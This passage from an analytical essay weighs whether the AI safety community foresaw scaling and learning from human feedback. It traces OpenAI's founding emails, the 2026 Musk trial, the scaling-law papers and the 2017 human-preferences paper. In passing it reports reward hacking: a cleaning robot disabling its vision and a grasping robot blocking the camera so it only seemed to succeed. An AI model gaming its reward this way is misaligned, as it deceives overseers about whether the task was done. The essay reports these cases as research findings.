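Sutskever also made checkable forecasts. Within three years, he wrote, robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test. By July 2020 only the chatbots had arguably arrived. AI later solved famous open problems in mathematics, but about six years behind his schedule. He expected OpenAI to "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs subtly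 altered to fool a network) by the end of August 2017, but researchers were still struggling with them years later. He was right about the direction but far too optimistic about the dates, the opposite of Sutton's mistake about Go.

The founders also expected to scale something other than language models. In his memo, Sutskever described finding the algorithm by running agents against one another in a competitive simulation. In January 2018 Brockman still called this kind of self-play "a credible path", and cited the Dota program and DeepMind's AlphaGo as proof. By December Altman was reporting fast progress on language, but for the following year he hoped to generate short stories and "a good dialogue bot". The founders weren't entirely wrong, because self-play is a form of the trial-and-error learning that later greatly improved language models. But anyone who credits them with foreseeing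 language models in 2017 is interpreting the emails with hindsight.

In the March 2024 post, OpenAI says its leaders came to realize in early 2017 that human-level AI would take vast amounts of computation and "billions of dollars per year". OpenAI was defending itself against Musk at the time, and the need for money was its main justification for creating a for-profit company. The founders did turn towards computation in their 2017 emails, but they seem to have had a smaller sum in mind, since Sutskever's ceiling was $10 billion in total. By December 2018, Musk had left the board and was telling the others to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it".

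On this evidence, the founders' shared belief in scaling dates from mid-2017, about two and a half years before researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. It came from Sutskever and the Dota experiments. Musk and Altman supplied money and connections, but their worry about AI doesn't seem to have helped them predict how people would build it.

### When Sutskever and Brockman took up safety

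Influence in the other direction is easier to see. In early January 2016 someone sent Musk a post by Scott Alexander arguing that giving everyone powerful AI could be dangerous. Musk forwarded it to other founders. Sutskever replied within the hour and accurately restated the argument that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind first. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but thought sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruiting.

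So three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever could follow a fairly specialized safety argument and partly agreed with it. That goes well beyond signing the mild open letter of January 2015. The exchange also suggests some distance between OpenAI and the safety community, because a well-known rationalist was criticizing its founding idea from outside.

By September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were taking catastrophe seriously. While negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, they wrote to him and Altman that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wanted to prevent "an AGI dictatorship". They also apologized for letting the prospect of money distract them, and compared this with AI experts who dismiss safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough,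 and left the board the following February.

Brockman is the hardest founder to classify. He had not published on neural networks and, as far as his early emails show, fear of AI did not draw him to the field. In November 2015 he wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" whose message would appeal to researchers. He made his strongest statement about risk in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI should put increasing effort into controlling AI, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the same email he said OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He was an engineer who joined because of the project and had adopted the belief that AI was dangerous by about 2017. If he counts as an insider from then on, his forecast about solving safety counts as a failed insider prediction.

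In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, which gave the company a formal tie to the safety community. By OpenAI's figures, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant may have been close to a third of the money from other donors. On a mission page included in Open Philanthropy's grant files, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns".

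The grant makes the association rule very broad. If working for a company with a safety funder is enough to make someone an insider, all 55 people OpenAI employed in July 2017 were insiders, including those hired for robotics research. The grant also isn't evidence of the founders' ties in 2015, because it came fifteen months later, in spring 2017.

Sutskever moved into safety work much later, in 2023, when he helped set up and lead OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. At the 2026 trial he said it had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, around the time he left, and in June he co-founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence.

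### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed AGI up. This was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky thinks that building AGI would probably kill everyone. The tweet is still a first-hand account of Yudkowsky's influence, and it fits Altman's 2015 blog post and the people he thanked for reading it.

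Being influenced by the AI safety community doesn't make someone a member of it. Altman took from that community the idea that superhuman AI was coming and could be disastrous, but he drew more or less the opposite conclusion from it. He decided to build superhuman AI first, which many in the community thought was the worst possible response. If being influenced by Yudkowsky made someone an insider, people who read him and went to work on AI purely out of excitement would count too.

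The post also concerns the decision to start OpenAI, and doesn't cover where its technical strategy came from. Sutskever had been training large networks since around 2011, and he got the idea from working with other neural network researchers. Yudkowsky may deserve some credit, or blame, for the existence of a company where Sutskever could spend more on computation, but he doesn't get credit for Sutskever's prediction that this would work.

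### The founders argue over who cared about safety

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission he had paid for. When the case reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026, each side claimed that it had wanted safe AI and that the other had wanted control. Musk testified that he had had "extreme concerns" about AI for a very long time, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had not prioritized safety and had called employees who focused on it "jackasses". One employee later testified that Musk had called him a jackass when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

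Musk also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about that. Savitt implied that Musk's worry grew whenever somebody else was in charge, though he didn't attack the worry itself. The 2017 emails give him some support, since Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control. But they don't show that the worry was fake, because someone who sincerely fears AI might well want to control it.

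Brockman and Sutskever also questioned Altman's motives long before the trial. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI. But in their September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever had asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals and why the chief executive title mattered so much to him. In court, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct had not been conducive to "any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

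The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding whether his allegations were true. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine advisory jurors found that he had filed his lawsuit too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form covered only the time limit. Musk said he would appeal. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled much, since the judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as reported in Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

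The trial gives good reason to distrust the self-description rule when it is applied today. By 2026 a reputation for having cared about safety was very valuable to both men, which it had not been in early 2015. Others in the community weren't eager to claim them as members. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which had welcomed Musk and Sutskever to San Juan. He told Axios, in *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, that he thought the motive was power rather than love of humanity.

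### Who counts, and when

Under the work rule, the verdicts depend on whether starting a company to make AI turn out well counts as safety work. If it does, all eleven founders became insiders on 11 December 2015. That standard seems too loose, because their daily work was to make AI more capable, and any AI company could then create insiders by announcing a good mission. The verdicts below therefore count only research or jobs aimed directly at preventing a catastrophe. For association, they count ties to safety organisations outside OpenAI, including the 2017 grant. Each cell gives the verdict for December 2015 and then for today.

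| Founder | Work | Belief | Self-description | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | no → no | yes → yes | unclear → yes | yes → yes |
| Altman | no → no | yes → yes | unclear → unclear | yes → yes |
| Brockman | no → no | borderline → yes | no → unclear | no → yes |
| Sutskever | no → yes | borderline → yes | no → yes | yes → yes |
| Schulman | no → yes | unclear → probably | no → unclear | no → yes |
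| Karpathy, Kingma, Zaremba | no → no | unclear → unclear | no → unclear | no → yes |
| Blackwell, Cheung, Vagata | no → no | unclear → unclear | no → unclear | no → unclear |

Schulman qualifies as an insider because of his work. He co-wrote an early paper on safety problems in 2016, and in 2024 he left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. His later jobs make it less certain that he still qualifies today. Kingma also went to Anthropic in 2024, but changing employers doesn't show what he works on or why.

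The date used to decide who counts as an insider hardly matters for Musk and Altman. They were worried about AI before they founded OpenAI and still say they are, but neither was the source of its confidence in scaling. The date matters most for Sutskever, who was the source of that confidence. When he argued in January 2015 that large networks would succeed, he was a Google researcher whose only clear ties to AI safety were a conference and a signature on a mild letter. Today he runs a company with "safe" in its name. Applying the rules as of today would credit the safety community with a prediction he made as a mainstream machine learning researcher, eight years before he began working on safety.

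## Dario Amodei and the authors of the scaling laws

Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and published on AI safety before he helped show at OpenAI how reliably language models improve with size. He also helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, and left at the end of 2020 to found the AI company Anthropic. He belonged to both the AI safety community and mainstream AI research, more clearly than anyone else who gets credit for scaling. It is less obvious which group gave him the idea, or where his nine co-authors on the scaling laws paper belong.

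### Speech recognition, then safety

By 2005 Amodei had read some of Yudkowsky's early writing, but AI looked far off to him. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, an August 2023 interview, he told Patel that Sutskever's 2012 image recognition network made him think AI was starting to work. He joined Andrew Ng's group at Baidu, where his job was to build the best speech recognition system he could, with plenty of data and GPUs. He added layers, trained for longer, used more data, and kept seeing the same regular improvement. He calls this "beginner's luck", and contrasts his task with that of an academic, who has to come up with something clever and new. At first he assumed the pattern was specific to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI began, he met Sutskever, who told him that models "just want to learn". By 2017 he had seen the pattern again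 in robotics and in the Dota experiments.

Part of this account is on public record. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained a network of fixed size on increasing amounts of English speech, up to about 12,000 hours. Its word error rate fell from 29.2% with 120 hours of training data to 13.8% with 1,200 and 8.5% with 12,000. They described this as a power law in which ten times the data cuts the error by about 40%. The second tenfold increase fits that description, but the first cut the error by 53%, so this law was rougher than later ones. They concluded that speech recognition would keep improving with more labelled data. Amodei is listed first among the 34 authors only because the list is alphabetical.

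Amodei made this dated and correct scaling prediction before he was known for any safety research, though it covered only one task. His confidence in scaling came from working for a company that wanted a better product, not from reading Yudkowsky.

Six months later Amodei was at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and had turned to safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish (side effects). If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). People can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional checks (scalable oversight). It shouldn't experiment with putting a wet mop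 in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). Christiano and Schulman were co-authors, and the acknowledgements thank Sutskever, Brockman, Karnofsky, Ord and the physicist Jared Kaplan.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" placed two older safety institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, in a more philosophical "Futurist Community", and said that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. On a strict self-description test, one of the best-known early papers in AI safety might therefore count as mainstream machine learning. The work rule handles it better, because the paper called for research that would help against long-term risks as well as short-term ones. Amodei is an insider by work from June 2016, and also by belief today, since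 he has put the chance that AI turns out very badly at 25%.

### The Big Blob of Compute

At OpenAI Amodei wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still holds the hypothesis, according to which clever techniques matter little and only a few things matter much. He thought he had listed seven:

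1. The amount of raw computation.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data, which should cover a broad range.
4. How long training lasts.
5. An objective that can "scale to the moon", such as predicting the next word, or reaching a goal through reinforcement learning.
6. and 7. Normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network stable so that the computation flows smoothly.

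The list is more specific than Sutton's Bitter Lesson, which does not recommend collecting a broad range of text. The fifth item also covers both main stages of training a current language model, first on text and then on rewards, among which Amodei includes learning from human feedback. If he wrote this down before 2019, it was an impressive forecast.

Amodei appears never to have published the document, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily check it. Its date is also uncertain. He dates the hypothesis to 2017 and says that Sutton's essay came out "a couple years later", which roughly fits its publication in March 2019. But he also says that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of when his colleagues first had results, since he describes Alec Radford as working on GPT-1 in 2017. Either date is before Sutton's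 essay, but he may have written the document before or after December 2017, when researchers at Baidu published power laws for four kinds of task.

The missing text matters more than the missing date, because a list recalled eight years later tends to keep the items that turned out to be right. The original may have contained others, and may have been more tentative. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes Amodei writing memos at OpenAI on a computer with no network connection and handing out printed copies, which would make any surviving copy hard to date. Former colleagues could confirm that the document existed and roughly what was in it. Until someone publishes it, the document is decent evidence that Amodei thought this way before 2019, but it can't count as a prediction on public record.

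### How sure he was

Amodei told Patel that he wasn't sure about the scaling of language models when he first saw it in 2019. He called it "a 50/50 thing", but claimed that success was much more likely than anyone else thought. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it could do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression.

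Amodei now gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center". His earlier 50% estimate, as he recalls it, had no deadline and no comparably definite outcome, so the two figures don't show him growing more confident in the same prediction.

A 50% forecast is hard to include in a count of hits and misses because it is neither. Forecasters often use the Brier score instead, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If scaling worked, someone who had said 50% scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and someone who had said 10% scores 0.81. Amodei would score much better than most sceptics without having been confident. But calculating the score requires probabilities that people wrote down at the time, and his is a recollection.

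Amodei has also been wrong about scaling in both directions. After GPT-3, in 2020, he suspected that the models had already grasped the essence of language, and that adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than making them bigger. Further scaling then worked better than he expected. He told Patel that he "was not prescient" about this, and that he has been wrong about most things when he relied on theoretical pictures of the future. The opposite mistake came earlier. According to 凤凰网, his safety team worried before GPT-3's training started that the model might reach the level of AGI, and this delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. GPT-3 was nowhere near that level. A tally that credits this team with taking scaling seriously should also include this overestimate.

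### The scaling laws of 2020

The best public evidence for this group's foresight is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020). The researchers trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They measured the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased the model's size, the data or the computation, provided the other two weren't limiting it. The network's shape hardly mattered, even when they changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40.

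For a model with N parameters and as much data and training as it can use, they found

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N reduces the loss by about 5%, because 2^(−0.076) is about 0.95. OpenAI was about to do much more than double N. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.30. A loss of L means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens, which here is about ten. GPT-3, released that May, had 175 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 1.60, or about five tokens. Making the model 117 times larger should therefore halve the number of tokens it is effectively choosing among, while halving the loss itself would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. GPT-3's real loss differed from the formula's result because OpenAI used other data and stopped training earlier than the formula assumes.

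This kind of curve has since predicted a new result as well as fitting past ones. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Its staff made the forecast shortly after the training run began, and it was accurate. They used a slightly different formula, which adds a constant for the error that no model can remove.

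The laws predict a model's loss, however, and knowing the loss is not enough to tell what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. They also noticed that two of their equations contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters, and concluded that the laws must break down by then. Their prediction that larger models would keep improving is much weaker than a prediction of human-level AI.

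### The correction of 2022

One of their main results was wrong. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with more computation has to decide how much of it to use for a bigger model and how much for more data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, where C is the computation. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.4 times as large but be trained on only 1.9 times as much data.

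Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and used three methods to estimate how best to split computation between model size and training data. All three gave exponents near 0.5 for both, so ten times the computation should go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a network makes as it learns. Developers lower it gradually during training, and a model does best when the schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all its models. A model judged partway through a long schedule looks worse than one whose schedule ended there, because its learning rate is still too high, so short training looked less effective than it was. The distortion was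 largest at small budgets, where it favoured small models trained for longer. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with the budget than it does. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then tested their own rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. The researchers estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed at least 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

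The equal split has held up better than some of the statistics behind it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the third method, disputes the very narrow margins of error that DeepMind's researchers reported. Developers now often depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more data is cheaper to run.

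Whoever gets credit for the 2020 paper should also get blame for its expensive error, which led several developers to spend two years training very large models on only about 300 billion tokens each. If the paper counts as AI safety work, the community got one important thing right and another wrong from the same experiments, and mainstream researchers at DeepMind corrected the error.

### The ten authors

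The stated aims of the 2020 paper do not concern safety, so any claim that it came from safety insiders has to rest on who wrote it. Some of its writers had worked on learning from human feedback, which OpenAI's safety researchers were developing. Amodei and Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, and Amodei, Brown, Radford and Wu co-wrote a September 2019 paper that applied the method to language models.

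| Author | Part in the 2020 paper | Safety work by January 2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Led the research | None known | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Led the research | None known | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Tests on an older type of network | None known | Joined Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Transformer code | Human feedback, 2017 and 2019 | Co-founded Anthropic |
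| Alec Radford | Transformer code and data | Human feedback, 2019 | Stayed at OpenAI until 2024 |
| Jeffrey Wu | Data | Human feedback, 2019 | Alignment research at OpenAI |
| Rewon Child, Scott Gray | Transformer code | None known | No part in founding Anthropic |
| Benjamin Chess | Data | None known | No part in founding Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Guidance throughout | Accident research, 2016; human feedback, 2017 and 2019 | Co-founded Anthropic |

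In January 2020, Amodei was the only one of the ten authors with a clear record of research on preventing AI accidents. If work on human feedback also counts as safety research, Brown, Radford and Wu bring the total to four, though including Radford is generous because he was known for GPT-1 and GPT-2. Today the total is seven if it again includes Radford, along with Henighan, Wu and the four who co-founded Anthropic. The association rule counts all ten at either date if Open Philanthropy's past funding of OpenAI is enough to make everyone who worked there an insider.

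If a majority of the authors must be insiders for the paper to count as an AI safety paper, it was a mainstream paper when it appeared and has since become an AI safety paper. The label changes in the same way if it depends on Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research. Both have since served as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the executive who oversees its precautions against dangerous models. Only a rule that requires just one insider makes it an AI safety paper both then and now, because Amodei was already an insider when it appeared.

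Kaplan is the best example of why the earlier date is fairer. He was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, and in a filmed conversation among the founders of Anthropic he says that he got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei kept showing him results from AI models to argue that they were very general, until he agreed. On this account, Kaplan came to scaling out of curiosity and friendship. By February 2021 he also had a formal tie to a safety funder, since *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy. He may have worried about AI before then, but there is little sign that this led him to study scaling.

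Still, the 2020 paper was not quite mainstream work, because AI safety researchers were close to it from the start, even though most of the people who carried it out were not safety researchers. Amodei guided the project, and the people thanked for discussing it or commenting on drafts include Christiano, Olah, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Olah and the four authors. The paper thus names six of Anthropic's seven co-founders, all except Amodei's sister Daniela.

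Amodei's own claims of credit are fairly modest in scope. He told Fortune (2023) that a group within OpenAI had believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models would keep improving with more computation, almost without end, and he thought the group was "among the first believers" in this. The second was that models needed something in addition to scale. He told Patel that this was because predicting text teaches a model facts about the world but leaves open what it should value. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he again credited his future co-founders with being among the first to see scaling, in 2019 and 2020. These claims are about a small group of colleagues, several of whom had no record in safety at the time, so they support a claim about AI safety as a whole only if the founders' later careers count retroactively.

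### The paper that came first

Researchers at Amodei's former employer had published power laws for language models more than two years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they divided a large training set into pieces of increasing size, starting in some cases with a tenth of a percent of the data and roughly doubling each time. They looked for the model size that did best on each piece and plotted its error. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

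In every task, the error followed a power law once there was enough data. Theory had mostly suggested an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but the measured ones were much closer to zero. For speech the exponent was about −0.30, so doubling the data cut the error by 19%. For language models that predict whole words it was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by 4%. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. These results are close to what people now credit to the OpenAI paper, including the finding that design matters less than one might think.

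The two teams disagreed about how fast data should grow with model size. The language results of Hestness and colleagues at Baidu imply that a model twice as large goes with about 2.7 times as much data. Kaplan's team thought 1.7 times was enough to avoid a penalty, and DeepMind later put the figure at 2. These figures come from different kinds of experiment, so they don't prove that Baidu was nearer the truth, but someone who had relied on Baidu's 2017 paper would have been less likely to neglect data.

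Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI named the Baidu paper as one of two that were perhaps closest to their own, and also cited work from 2001 that had found power laws between performance and the amount of data. People seldom mention the Baidu paper when they credit work on scaling, probably for several reasons. OpenAI followed its scaling laws within months with GPT-3, which made them famous, whereas Baidu had no comparable model. The Baidu team mostly varied the amount of data and used designs that the transformer soon replaced. Hoffmann and colleagues credited Kaplan's team with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude, which is accurate but leaves Baidu out.

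The nine Baidu researchers also had no reason to claim foresight. They wanted to know how much data and hardware a better product would need, and they wrote that it was already "widely believed" that larger models with more data would be more accurate. A group claims foresight when it remembers other people doubting it, but these researchers described their field as agreeing with them. No movement had an interest in remembering them as members, either.

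Hestness and colleagues cite speech results that Amodei and his colleagues published in 2015 as an earlier example of a power law. At least two of Hestness's co-authors, Sharan Narang and Gregory Diamos, had worked on those results with Amodei. A third Baidu author, Heewoo Jun, co-wrote OpenAI's follow-up paper of October 2020 with Kaplan, Henighan and Brown, which *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) cites. Baidu's speech group was mainstream by any reasonable rule, and Amodei himself helped bring the idea from there to OpenAI.

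## The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences

The AI safety community has a better claim to credit for learning from human feedback than for scaling. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern neural networks could learn complicated behaviour from people's judgments. Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote it, including Amodei and Brown, and most of the six had safety jobs at the time. Developers later used the approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn language models into chatbots, and Scott Alexander has listed it among effective altruism's achievements. But university researchers had been training programs on human judgments for years, and improving a method is different from predicting that people will use it.

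### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually writes a rule for rewarding the agent, the program being trained. In a video game, the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a good rule for scrambling an egg. A person could watch the agent and reward it by hand, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, then trained a reward model on those judgements to score the rest.

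Three things go on at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and adjusts itself to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts itself to fit all the choices so far, and the agent goes on training with the updated rewards.

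The reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The chance that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 95% if A leads by 3. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, and chess ratings work in much the same way.

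Training penalizes the reward model by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. If the model gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. Training therefore moves the scores towards values that give people's choices a high probability. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, the researchers assumed 10% of the answers were random, which lowers the 95% above to 91%.

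### How much feedback it needed

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Learned most of them, and matched or beat ordinary training on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
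| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Worked for much of each game |

Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so the robotics and Atari tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of human time each. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for an Atari game about $25, so human judgment was no longer much more expensive than computing. For the backflip, the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours while the person worked for less than an hour.

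The evidence had some weak points. Each result with real human feedback on the robotics tasks and games came from a single training run. Contractors supplied most of that feedback, but the researchers supplied it for two of the robotics tasks and for all three new behaviours at the bottom of the table. The agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert.

When people gave feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Amodei and Christiano had warned of this kind of reward hacking a year earlier in "Concrete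 Problems in AI Safety".

### Two companies and six authors

Christiano, Brown and Amodei worked on the paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. OpenAI's announcement calls the post "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team", which leaves out half of the authors if quoted alone, but the same paragraph names all three DeepMind researchers. Leike, Martic and Legg had announced the paper a day earlier in *Learning through human feedback* (2017), and The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) credited both companies. People probably remember it as OpenAI's work because OpenAI went on to apply the method to language models, and because Leike later moved there and took over Christiano's team.

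Classifying the authors by their employers at publication gives a third answer. By the time Christiano and colleagues presented the paper at a conference that December, Brown had moved to Google Brain. Google's parent company also owned DeepMind, so four of the six then worked for the same corporate group rather than for OpenAI.

The membership rules give these verdicts for June 2017:

| Author | Work | Belief | Self-description | Association |
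|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dario Amodei | yes | probably | yes | yes |
| Jan Leike | yes | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Miljan Martic | yes | unclear | unclear | borderline |
| Shane Legg | borderline | yes | unclear | yes |
| Tom Brown | borderline | unclear | unclear | yes |

Christiano and Amodei are clearly insiders. They had already published on AI accidents, and they signed the announcement that mentions OpenAI's safety team. Leike and Martic qualify by their jobs, because OpenAI describes its partners as "DeepMind's safety team". Leike had also co-written a 2016 paper with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, whereas Martic's only clear tie is the collaboration itself. Legg's job went far beyond safety, but he had publicly expressed worry about superintelligent machines for years. The three at OpenAI all count by association, because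 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in March 2017.

Applying the work rule to Brown would be circular, because his only known safety work by that date was this paper. The rule would make him an insider because he worked on the paper, and then make it an insiders' paper because he was an insider.

Even if Brown and Legg are not counted, four of the six authors are insiders by work, which is a majority. The 2020 scaling laws paper had ten authors, and only Amodei clearly qualified. Insiders by belief or self-description are not a majority, mostly because several people left no statement either way. If only the first author counts, the 2017 paper belongs to the safety community under all four rules. Crediting the community with this paper also doesn't depend on what anyone did later, so the credit is much sounder than for the scaling laws.

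### Earlier work at universities

The paper cites a long list of earlier work on teaching machines by human judgment, none of which came out of AI safety. Its authors never claimed that theirs was the first.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, had the central idea of modelling the human judge. In *TAMER* (2008), they had an agent learn to predict a trainer's approval and choose the action it expected the trainer to approve of most. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they reported tests with volunteers who pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, when most programs that learned alone had barely started to improve, though the best of them eventually did far better. At least a quarter of the trainers couldn't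 program.

Knox and Stone wanted agents to learn with fewer damaging mistakes, and they wanted ordinary people to be able to teach the agents. They did mention that a self-driving car shouldn't learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians, but this is everyday engineering safety. Their funding came from the US National Science Foundation and DARPA. They were mainstream researchers under any reasonable membership rule.

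TAMER used ratings rather than comparisons. A group in France, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, introduced comparisons in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). In their method, a robot demonstrates a behaviour and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot learns to estimate how the expert would rank new behaviours, uses the estimate to find a better one, and demonstrates that. They were interested in swarms of small robots, because an expert can't show a robot how to be one member of a swarm but can tell which of two swarms is doing better. The expert needed only to recognize better behaviour, which is also the first advantage that Christiano's team claimed for its method.

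A second group presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) at the same conference, so at least two groups had the idea by then. Richard Sutton co-wrote another forerunner from 2011, on training the controller of a prosthetic arm, so he would also get some credit in a tally based on the earliest work on human feedback.

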